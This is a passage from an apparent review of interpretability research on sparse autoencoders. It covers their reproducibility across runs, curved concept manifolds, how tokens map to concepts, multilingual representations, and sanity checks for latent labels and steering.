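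Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels more often described surface patterns such as a string of letters. Removing unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active.

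The directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but they weren't just noise. Together they filled much the same part of the space each time, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often represent the same region with different sets of axes. But the region takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, so two unrelated regions of that size would also overlap considerably.

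The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% at 5 million to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so a good reconstruction score is very little evidence that the latents are reproducible.

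| Work | Model | What differed between the dictionaries | Latents that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Random start | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Random start | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Random start | About 75% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | 50 million activations against 500 million | 29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, ReLU | Gemma 2 2B | 50 million activations against 500 million | 47% |

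These figures aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose, studied a different part of the network, and required only the decoder directions to match. All of these differences could affect the overlap, and it is unclear how much of the gap between 42% and 75% they explain.

### When could an SAE find the true features?

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, because two runs that disagree can't both have found the true features. But agreement isn't enough, since a systematic error such as absorption could cause the same omissions in every run.

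The theoretical results so far are mixed. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived an exact solution for SAEs and showed that they generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), their guarantee of recovery for extremely sparse features also requires that the dot product of any two features' directions is zero or negative. At most 8,192 directions can meet this condition in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the guarantee can't cover a model that stores millions of concepts in one layer. Cui and colleagues propose changing the weights in the loss to bring SAEs closer to the true features, and report that this makes the latents more interpretable.

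Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features with at most K active at once, that every combination of K features occurs, and that the features' directions don't overlap too much. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer latents at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least twice as many latents for some activations.

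Peng and colleagues give the informal example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which needs a second word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" then work better. This argument doesn't apply to absorption, because "short" never occurs without its first letter. They cover such hierarchies in a separate theorem.

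They also prove that dictionaries too small to hold every feature should still find the most common ones, if the number of active latents is suitable. Common latents should therefore persist as dictionaries grow. A general latent that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary has room for both it and the specific latents that replaced it.

Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their latents. With a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, the overlap was usually zero and never above 15%. In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, one of the two largest dictionaries recovered each level best, but some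 general latents disappeared and then returned.

This is the best evidence so far for a fixed set of features, but it has clear limits. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary, and the rarer latents may be much less stable. Embeddings of whole texts also may not behave like a chatbot's activations at a single token.

### Concepts that lie on curves

All of these results assume that a concept has a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that many concepts vary continuously and lie on curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. The model also uses these shapes. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre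 of "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

A circle shows why dictionaries could disagree about such a concept. Three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point on it, because any point is a weighted sum of its two nearest directions. Three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees do equally well. Every latent in one dictionary is at least 60 degrees from every latent in the other, so their cosine similarity is at most 0.5. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries have no latents in common, even though they describe the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the disagreement between random starts. It also fits the finding that unstable latents fill much the same region in every run.

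They distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a surface. It can capture the whole surface with a small, fixed group of latents that work together, or tile it with latents that each cover one part. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The SAEs used many partly redundant latents, more than the surface has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these latents would not guess that the model places years along a curve.

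Bhalla and colleagues partly reassembled the surfaces by looking for latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered surfaces for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they hadn't been looking for, uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions for similarity didn't help, which is a problem for anyone who groups latents that way. The researchers regard their method as an unreliable workaround until there are tools for finding surfaces directly.

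The researchers mostly chose concepts that vary continuously, so their results don't show what share of a model's concepts are curved. In the experiment with blended countries, activations switched abruptly from one country to another, which suggests that some other concepts are discrete.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, look for concepts as clusters of activations instead of directions. They took the activations at 100,000 token positions, compressed them to 50 dimensions with a method designed to keep neighbours together, and looked for dense clusters of at least 50 points. A cluster can have any shape, and a token can belong to it by degrees. Across the layers of nine models and model versions, the median share of tokens that fell into a cluster was about 45%, with a drop from roughly 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The method therefore finds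 no concept for more than half the tokens in a typical layer, so it cannot yet replace SAEs. Clusters corresponded closely between Qwen models of different sizes but only weakly between model families, which is some evidence against a single set of concepts common to all models.

### Concepts that move with the context

Even when a concept has a direction, that direction may differ between contexts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took eight neutral contexts for each concept and found the direction that best promoted the concept's words in each context. When they transferred a direction to another context, it kept only 10–40% of its alignment. This differs from the problem of a word having several senses, because the concept stays the same. A single direction for a concept, such as one from the J-lens, is therefore an average over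 contexts and may fit any particular context badly.

The changes are partly predictable, though. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied six model families in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They found that context moves each concept differently, and that how much the movement varies is related to properties such as how concrete a word is. Patterns of movement in one model predicted those in another better than chance. A dictionary might therefore need to describe both a concept's usual position and how context shifts it, which an ordinary SAE does not do.

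### Real concepts or useful divisions?

One reading of this evidence is that models have definite concepts and the tools are imprecise. Absorption supports this reading because the SAE makes this error even on artificial data where the right answer is known, and changing the loss greatly reduces it. The findings that agreement increases with more data and that common latents persist also support this reading. If it is right, dictionaries should converge as methods improve.

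The other reading is that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses. A dictionary with one latent for "starts with L" and a dictionary with separate latents for capital and lowercase L can both be accurate. On a circle, no three directions are more correct than any other three, so better tools wouldn't find a correct set.

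Different readings are probably right for different concepts, and testing the model's behaviour can sometimes show which one applies. At the token "short", the model's answer depended on the S direction even though the general latent was inactive, so the dictionary misrepresented something the model uses. A similar test for "blue square" would check whether later layers respond to it differently from the sum of "blue" and "square". If they don't, the merged latent is only shorthand for the two concepts.

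If one dictionary has no latent for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that a latent is reproducible before studying it. For a small dictionary, the check can be as simple as training it again from another random start and seeing whether the latent reappears.

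## How do tokens correspond to concepts?

Researchers usually name a latent or a direction with a word, and they often compare models by counting words in a readout. Both are harder because tokens and concepts don't correspond one to one. "Safety" and "protection" can express the same concept, "northeastern" takes four tokens in some models, and the token "care" can mean nursing or be the start of "careening".

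### Different words for one meaning

When a model learns to predict text, only the word that actually came next counts as right. After "practice the following sun", Llama 3.2 1B gives "safety" and "protection" about 32% probability each. The text continues with "safety", so training pushes "protection" down as if it were wrong. Zheng and Shani designed *Conceptizer* to reward both words. For this they needed a list of which words can replace which, and they built it in four steps from nouns, verbs and adjectives in web pages:

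1. Two language models and the dictionary WordNet propose substitutes for a word. Only one of the models sees the sentence, so many proposals fit other senses of the word.
2. A third language model reads the sentence and judges which substitutes would keep its meaning and grammar. It does this three times, and a substitute needs only one approval.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the occurrences of each word into senses, according to how far their approved substitutes overlap.
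4. Senses of different words become one concept if they share at least a third of their combined words.

Whether two words mean the same thing depends on the sentence. For "safety" in the sentence about sun safety, the judge kept "protection", "prevention" and "care" out of 43 candidates. It rejected "security" there, but accepted it in 22 of the 25 sentences with "safety". A fixed list of sets can't fully capture this. Concept number 1450, for example, contains "safety", "protection" and "security" in every context.

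It also contains "fortress", "bunker" and "moat", because it began as a merger of one sense of "bulwark" with one sense of "defence". These two senses share 25 of their 72 words, or 34.7%. They would have stayed separate if the threshold had been 35% instead of a third, so the total of 9,061 concepts depends partly on the threshold Zheng and Shani chose. The list also comes from word substitutes, not activations, so it doesn't show how many concepts a model has.

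### One word cut into several tokens

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". These pieces have little to do with the meaning of the whole word, so the model has to assemble that meaning itself. To look for traces of this process, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to identify the token at an activation's position and the tokens nearby. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the classifiers became much less accurate in the early layers at identifying both that token and the ones before it. Other tokens didn't show this drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole.

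They then tried to use this effect to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. They gave a sequence of tokens a high score if information about those tokens faded between layers 1 and 9 while information about the tokens just outside the sequence remained. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. About 45% of these were multi-token words or named entities, but the method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. The results for Llama 3 8B were worse. The fading is a useful clue that the model assembles tokens into units, but it is a poor way to list those units.

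*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the last token comes to represent the whole word. The researchers took the activation at the last token of a word such as "unhappiness", split into "un", "h" and "appiness", and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. Llama 2 7B wrote the full word in 64% of cases when the activation came from layers 5 to 7. It did so from at least one layer for 77.4% of words. The other 22.6% may have no single representation in the model, or this test may fail to detect it. The model could also recover some misspelled words. When a word had letters added, removed or swapped, the activation at its last token was closest to the correct word about 40% of the time.

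A model can fail to assemble even a common word from its pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) split words that are normally single tokens and compared the activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, "fo" and "lder" gave a cosine similarity of 0.94 near the end of the model, while "fo" and "od" gave only 0.51. After "ad" and "vanced", the model continued much as it would after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", its predictions included "raft" and "iet", as though the final letter had begun "draft" or "diet".

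To find where the model combines the pieces of a word, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one part of the model from a successful split into a failed one. When the words differed in their first piece, as with "po|or" and "err|or", copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When they differed in their last piece, as with "fo|lder" and "fo|od", copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the output of the same layer's MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. They found the same pattern in twelve models, within the first 6–30% of layers. Their method requires an intact version of each word for comparison, so it can't show whether the same process handles rare names and technical terms that always take several tokens.

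### Reading out concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one direction per token, so the closest it can come to "black hole" is "black" or "hole". Averaging the two directions doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would get the same average. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, which works in two stages.

In the first stage, the J-lens or a similar readout supplies possible first tokens, such as "black". The model under study receives the original text and one of these tokens, and completes the token into a full concept. The completed concepts form a set of candidates.

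The second stage gives each candidate a direction of its own. The model reads a fixed prompt that asks it to remember the candidate and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The candidate is the only part of the prompt that changes, so differences between the activations over this last sentence should reflect it:

v = α₁(h₁ − μ₁) + α₂(h₂ − μ₂) + … + αₙ(hₙ − μₙ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at positions in the sentence about Paris, and each μ is the usual activation at that position. The weights α add to 1, and the researchers set them using 300 single-token words, for which the J-lens already provides a direction for comparison. Concept Lens then converts v to the layer under study, measures how well it agrees with the original activation, and ranks the candidate alongside every token in the vocabulary.

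On another 500 single-token words, the researchers tested whether the second stage could recover a word from its pieces. They split "airport" into "air" and "port", for example, computed a direction from the split version and found the closest of the 500 original directions. The closest direction belonged to the correct word for 98.0–99.8% of words across five models. When they averaged the directions of the two pieces instead, the match was correct for at most 66.8% of words.

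The main benchmark contains 2,400 unfinished sentences, and completing each one requires a concept that the sentence doesn't name. For example, one sentence describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The unnamed concept is "black hole", and the answer is "event horizon". Every concept takes two to four tokens in all five models. About 37% of the concepts are single written words, such as "blackmail".

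| Method | Right concept in the top ten, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Concept Lens starting from the J-lens | 36.6% |
| Concept Lens starting from the R-lens | 54.5% |
| Directions for a fixed list of 38,400 concepts | 21.7% |

These figures are somewhat generous, because a success counts if it occurs at any layer in a range of middle layers. Most failures come from the first stage. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases. The fixed list did badly mainly because, despite its length, it contained only about a quarter of the concepts.

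The candidates come from a model that has read the text, so a good candidate could reflect clues in the sentence rather than the activation. To test this, the researchers paired sentences that required different concepts, kept the candidates fixed, and swapped the activations. In one model, Qwen3.6 27B, the share of right concepts in the top ten fell from 68.9% to 3.6%, so the ranking depends heavily on the activation. The ranking can also distinguish concepts that share a first token, though less reliably. Of 37 such pairs, Concept Lens chose correctly in both directions for 19 to 26, depending on the model. Guessing would give about nine.

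The directions also affect what the model does. Replacing one concept's direction with another's brought the answer that fits the new concept into the top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions. Nobody knows how often the models form the expected concept while producing an answer, so some of the failures may not be due to the method.

### One token with several meanings

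In the vocabulary of Zheng and Shani, "safety" belongs to nine concepts. One of these concepts consists of words like "deliverance", "rescue" and "salvation", and another of words like "lifelines" and "ropes". "Protection" belongs to 22 concepts. The token "care" belongs to 45 concepts in Llama's vocabulary, 12 of them only because it is the first piece of longer words such as "careening" and "carelessness".

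To turn a model's next-token probabilities into concept probabilities, Zheng and Shani divide each token's probability equally among its concepts:

P(concept) = sum of P(token) / (number of concepts the token belongs to), over all tokens in the concept

In the sentence about sun safety, "safety" and "protection" each have a probability of 32.1%. "Safety" contributes 32.1/9 = 3.57% to concept 1450, and "protection" contributes 32.1/22 = 1.46%. Small contributions from other words bring the concept's total to 5.23%, although its two main words have a combined probability of 64.2%.

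The figure is low because of the rule for dividing the probability. The concept that contains "salvation" gets the same 3.57% from "safety" as concept 1450 does, even though "salvation" makes no sense after "the following sun". If both words counted fully towards concept 1450, it would get over 64%. We can't tell from next-token probabilities alone which figure is right, because they don't show the sense in which the model would use the word.

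The activations may contain information about a phrase's meaning that is missing from its tokens. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Llama 3.1 8B processed the same phrase in a sarcastic context and in a sincere one. Concept Lens ranked "humour or irony" 3rd in the first case and 4,930th in the second, although the phrase's tokens were identical. This is a single chosen example.

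### Training on meanings instead of tokens

*Conceptizer* follows earlier attempts to reward a model for predicting the right meaning. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B to predict synonyms of the next noun, or more general terms for it, taken from WordNet or from a language model given the sentence. It used "synonym" loosely, giving "pie" and "cookie" as examples for "cake". A later method by Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani instead rewards the total probability of all the acceptable words.

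The sun safety example shows how these losses differ. Suppose that "safety", "protection" and "care" are all acceptable, with probabilities of 0.321, 0.321 and 0.0097:

- Ordinary training uses only the observed word, "safety", and gives a loss of −ln 0.321 = 1.14.
- Iyer and colleagues average the losses of the three words, which gives (1.14 + 1.14 + 4.64)/3 = 2.30.
- Zhang and colleagues add the probabilities first, which gives −ln 0.652 = 0.43.

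The averaged loss pushes hardest on "care", because it is lowest when all three words are equally likely. The pooled loss depends only on their total probability, so one word could have nearly all of it. Zheng and Shani show that both are special cases of their own loss, which sets a target for each concept and gives more weight to synonyms that the judge accepts more often.

In the example, the target for concept 1450 is 68.7%. But every token in that concept also belongs to at least one other, and each token's probability is divided equally among its concepts, so the concept's probability can never exceed 50%. About 58% of the targets for Llama have the same problem. Training can still move the model in the intended direction, but it also slightly raises the probabilities of "fortress" and "bunker", because it rewards every word in the concept.

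Iyer and colleagues report that concept training beat ordinary training on all seven of their benchmarks, but the concept-trained models' scores varied widely. On a test with three possible answers, four of these models scored 33–35%, about the level of guessing, while the best ordinarily trained model scored 87%. The researchers also compared 32 concept-trained models with only eight ordinarily trained ones, which gave concept training more chances to produce the top score.

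The evidence for *Conceptizer* is more consistent. Zheng and Shani trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models gave acceptable synonyms 2.2 to 3.1 times as much probability as they did after ordinary training, measured on new text at positions with a concept target. Scores on science questions rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points, though prediction of text as a whole got slightly worse. Some of these gains may have little to do with meaning. A control that used synonyms borrowed from other words also raised the probability of the right synonyms, though by less, and giving extra weight to the observed word led to similar benchmark scores. None of these tests shows whether a trained model represents concept 1450 as a unit in its activations.

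### The same concept in different languages

Translation offers a clearer test of whether models map different tokens to one concept, because "small" and "petit" share a meaning but no spelling pattern that a tokenizer could use. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the same core latents were active when researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Models can also share grammar across languages. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied how Gemma 2B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and found one direction for the subject's number that serves both English and Spanish. Using the direction they found in English, they could change the number of the verb that the model predicted in Spanish.

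Translations rarely match exactly in meaning, so *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting a sentence from one script to the other replaces all its tokens but keeps its meaning. Karne recorded which SAE latents were active at the last token of each sentence in five Gemma 3 models, then divided the number active in both versions by the number active in either.

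| Sentences compared | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If each version activates 100 latents, an overlap of 0.58 means about 73 are shared, compared with 44 for unrelated sentences. Changing every token made slightly less difference than rewording the sentence. The overlap between scripts grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. The study used only 30 sets of sentences and didn't test whether the shared latents affect the model's output.

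Serbian may be an unusually easy case, because both scripts are in everyday use and the models were probably trained on plenty of text in each. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a study in which writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activated a largely different set of latents. That study focused on latents associated with particular languages, which may depend on the script more than latents for meaning do.

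The amount of context also matters. Jermyn and Gurnee, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for September 2025, compared English paragraphs with their French translations. The two versions shared more active latents in the last sentence than in the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the reverse, so the increase probably doesn't come from latents that are active regardless of topic. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model's representation of meaning depends less on the language as the text goes on. A test on isolated words could therefore underestimate how many latents two languages share.

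Models still have to produce words in a particular language. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found very similar latents across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers. This fits the earlier J-lens experiment, in which Claude named the wrong language after a swap but kept writing fluent Spanish. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that most earlier studies also place language-specific features in the first and last layers, although its own answer, given in its full title, is "everywhere".

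*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) intervened on latents from reasoning in several languages and found that those with similar geometry were not always interchangeable. To show that two languages share a concept, researchers therefore need to swap the representations and check that the model behaves as expected, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did for grammatical number.

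### Consequences for extracting concepts

A list of tokens can't name every concept. Of the 49,387 words in Zheng and Shani's vocabulary, only 14,836 are single tokens in Llama, and 135 of the 9,061 concepts contain no single-token word. In Falcon3, which has a different tokenizer, 23,992 of the words are single tokens and only 32 concepts lack one. The tokenizer therefore partly determines which concepts a token-based readout can name. The gap is probably much larger for names and technical terms, because Zheng and Shani started from common English words.

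A single token is also not enough to recover a concept. "Black" could belong to "black hole" or "black coffee", and at "ort" the model has not yet processed the rest of "northeastern". To study the whole word, researchers usually have to read the activation at its last token, after a few layers have combined the pieces. Researchers who label a latent from its strongest examples need to see the text before the highlighted token, because "astern" alone would suggest a concept related to ships.

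Counting tokens can overstate or understate the number of concepts. "Safety" and "protection" in a readout may be two names for one concept, "black" and "hole" may be two parts of one, and "bank" in two different sentences may be two concepts. This matters when researchers compare versions of a model. In the sun safety example, ordinary training left Llama 3.2 1B with a probability of 34.0% for "safety" and 38.6% for "protection", while *Conceptizer* left it with 25.5% and 42.1%. The probability of "safety" alone differs by a quarter, but the total for the two words differs by only about 7%. The total is a better measure of the concept, as long as training hasn't also changed what the words mean.

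## How can an extracted concept be tested?

Counting latents or comparing them between models only makes sense if they represent what their labels suggest. Someone who labels a latent "insecure code" is predicting when it will be active, and usually what will happen if they strengthen or suppress it. Researchers test such predictions in four main ways, listed from weakest to strongest. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains directly on activations with labelled examples.

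| Test | What passing shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest examples look alike | The latent responds to some pattern at the top of its range | Weaker examples may not fit, and the pattern may come from the text alone |
| The label predicts where the latent is active | The label describes the latent's activity on the texts in the test | The model may not use the latent |
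| The latent detects the concept better than a simple probe | The dictionary is useful for detection | The latent may track something that usually accompanies the concept |
| Steering or ablating the latent changes behaviour as the label predicts | The latent's direction affects that behaviour | The effect may hold only for some prompts, or come from other concepts that overlap with the direction |

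### Plausible labels for meaningless latents

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Probing, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

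Large dictionaries make it easy to mistake chance results for real concepts. If a meaningless latent has a one in a thousand chance of passing a test, about 74 latents in a dictionary of 73,728 meaningless ones will pass by luck. A researcher who publishes only the best examples may be publishing these.

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the tokens it receives. A latent that responds to a particular word can therefore get an accurate label, probably not by luck alone. Coherent examples may reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For an SAE, one alternative is a dictionary that had little chance to learn.

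### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built dictionaries of this kind. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens, and stopped part of each SAE from learning:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays random, and the SAE learns only when to activate it.
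- With a frozen encoder, the weighted sum that activates each latent stays random, and the SAE learns only the threshold and the directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.

One test of labels used 200 latents drawn at random from each SAE. GPT-4o mini labelled each latent, and a second copy used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

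The other tests gave these results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, all starting from uniformly random directions:

| Version | Share of variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

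The paper's main comparison is closer because it uses the best random version for each measure. The random versions score 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder whose random directions roughly matched the spread of real activations, so it depended slightly on the data.

In the editing test, researchers copy latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second, so an edit with no effect should score about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder achieved less than a third of the trained SAE's gain. At layer 19 of the same model, every version, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so we can learn almost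 nothing about SAEs from the test at that layer.

Only the soft-frozen version, the least random of the three, came close to the trained SAE on both labels and editing. A soft-frozen latent can learn a good deal about a concept. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts concept satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 with the concept, reduced the editing score only to 0.681 and the detection score to 0.637.

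None of the three versions randomised the encoder and the decoder together, so the results show that partly random dictionaries get much of the score that trained ones get on common benchmarks, not that SAEs learn nothing. Across several layers, models and random versions, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

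They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 features, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. This fits the earlier finding that dictionaries miss rare concepts, and may help explain why dictionaries from different random starts disagree most about latents that are rarely active.

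The artificial activations were unusually crowded. Twenty random features in 100 dimensions typically disturb a reading by about 0.45, compared with 0.07 in the earlier example with 4,096 numbers. But crowding doesn't fully explain the failures. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its random versions again did nearly as well as the trained one.

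### Comparing a latent with a probe

In the detection test, researchers find the latent whose average strength differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession, sentiment, language or news topic. They then train a classifier on that latent alone. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that random dictionaries do well on this test because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A score of 0.72 is therefore hard to interpret without another method's score for comparison.

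The obvious test is to compare an extracted concept with a probe on the full activation, which is hard to beat. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind expected classifiers built from a few interpretable latents to be more robust than ordinary probes, and so to generalise better to kinds of text absent from the training data. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that this prediction was mostly false.

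A latent can be useful even when a probe detects the same concept better. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. A latent can reveal a concept nobody was looking for, and a researcher can then collect examples and train a probe to detect it. Comparing how well the two methods detect a known concept doesn't measure this benefit.

### A latent that tracks something simpler

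Outperforming a probe doesn't show that a latent's label is right either, because the latent and the probe may rely on the same shortcut. An obvious shortcut arises when a model is trained against an automatic checker. The checker can accept only solutions that reach a final answer, so the solutions it marks correct are also complete. A latent that seems to track good reasoning may therefore track only completeness, the problem named in the title of *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026).

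An invented example shows how convincing such a latent could look. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and 400 hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The checker rejects those 400 and accepts 450 of the 600 complete solutions. A latent that is active exactly when a solution is complete would agree with the checker on the 450 accepted solutions and the 400 unfinished ones, so its accuracy would be 85%. Most of its strongest examples would be tidy, correct solutions, and a language model might well label it "sound mathematical reasoning".

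Among the 600 complete solutions, however, the latent is always active, so it can't distinguish the 450 correct ones from the 150 wrong ones. Testing only on complete solutions would expose this problem. So would comparing the latent with a baseline program that only checks whether a final answer is present, because that program would also score 85%.

Another test is to cut off correct solutions just before the final answer. The remaining reasoning is unchanged, so a latent for sound reasoning should still be active and a latent for completeness shouldn't. Researchers should also measure the latent's activation at several points in each solution, because a latent that becomes active only at the last line can hardly be responding to the reasoning before it.

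Steering could also mislead the researcher here if strengthening the latent makes the model finish sooner. Fewer solutions would then hit the length limit, and the checker would accept more solutions even if the reasoning were no better. The researcher would have to repeat the experiment with a length limit high enough for every solution to finish, and see whether accuracy still rises.

### Do better-labelled latents steer better?

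To steer with a latent, researchers add its direction to the activation, scaled to some multiple of the latent's usual maximum strength. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, scores the result with a language model as judge. The judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F):

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

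An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the whole score is zero, as when a model mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this score to test whether SAEs with more accurate labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, across three models, five SAE types and six sparsity levels. To measure steering, they sampled 100 labelled latents per SAE and tried six strengths on ten instructions. They chose the best strength using five of the instructions and scored it on the other five.

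They then compared the SAEs in pairs. Kendall's τ is 1 if the SAE with the better labels always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relation. Across all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs. τ was highest, at 0.54, for the sparsest SAEs. It was −0.22 for SAEs with about 520 active latents, but each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs, and the negative value could easily be due to chance.

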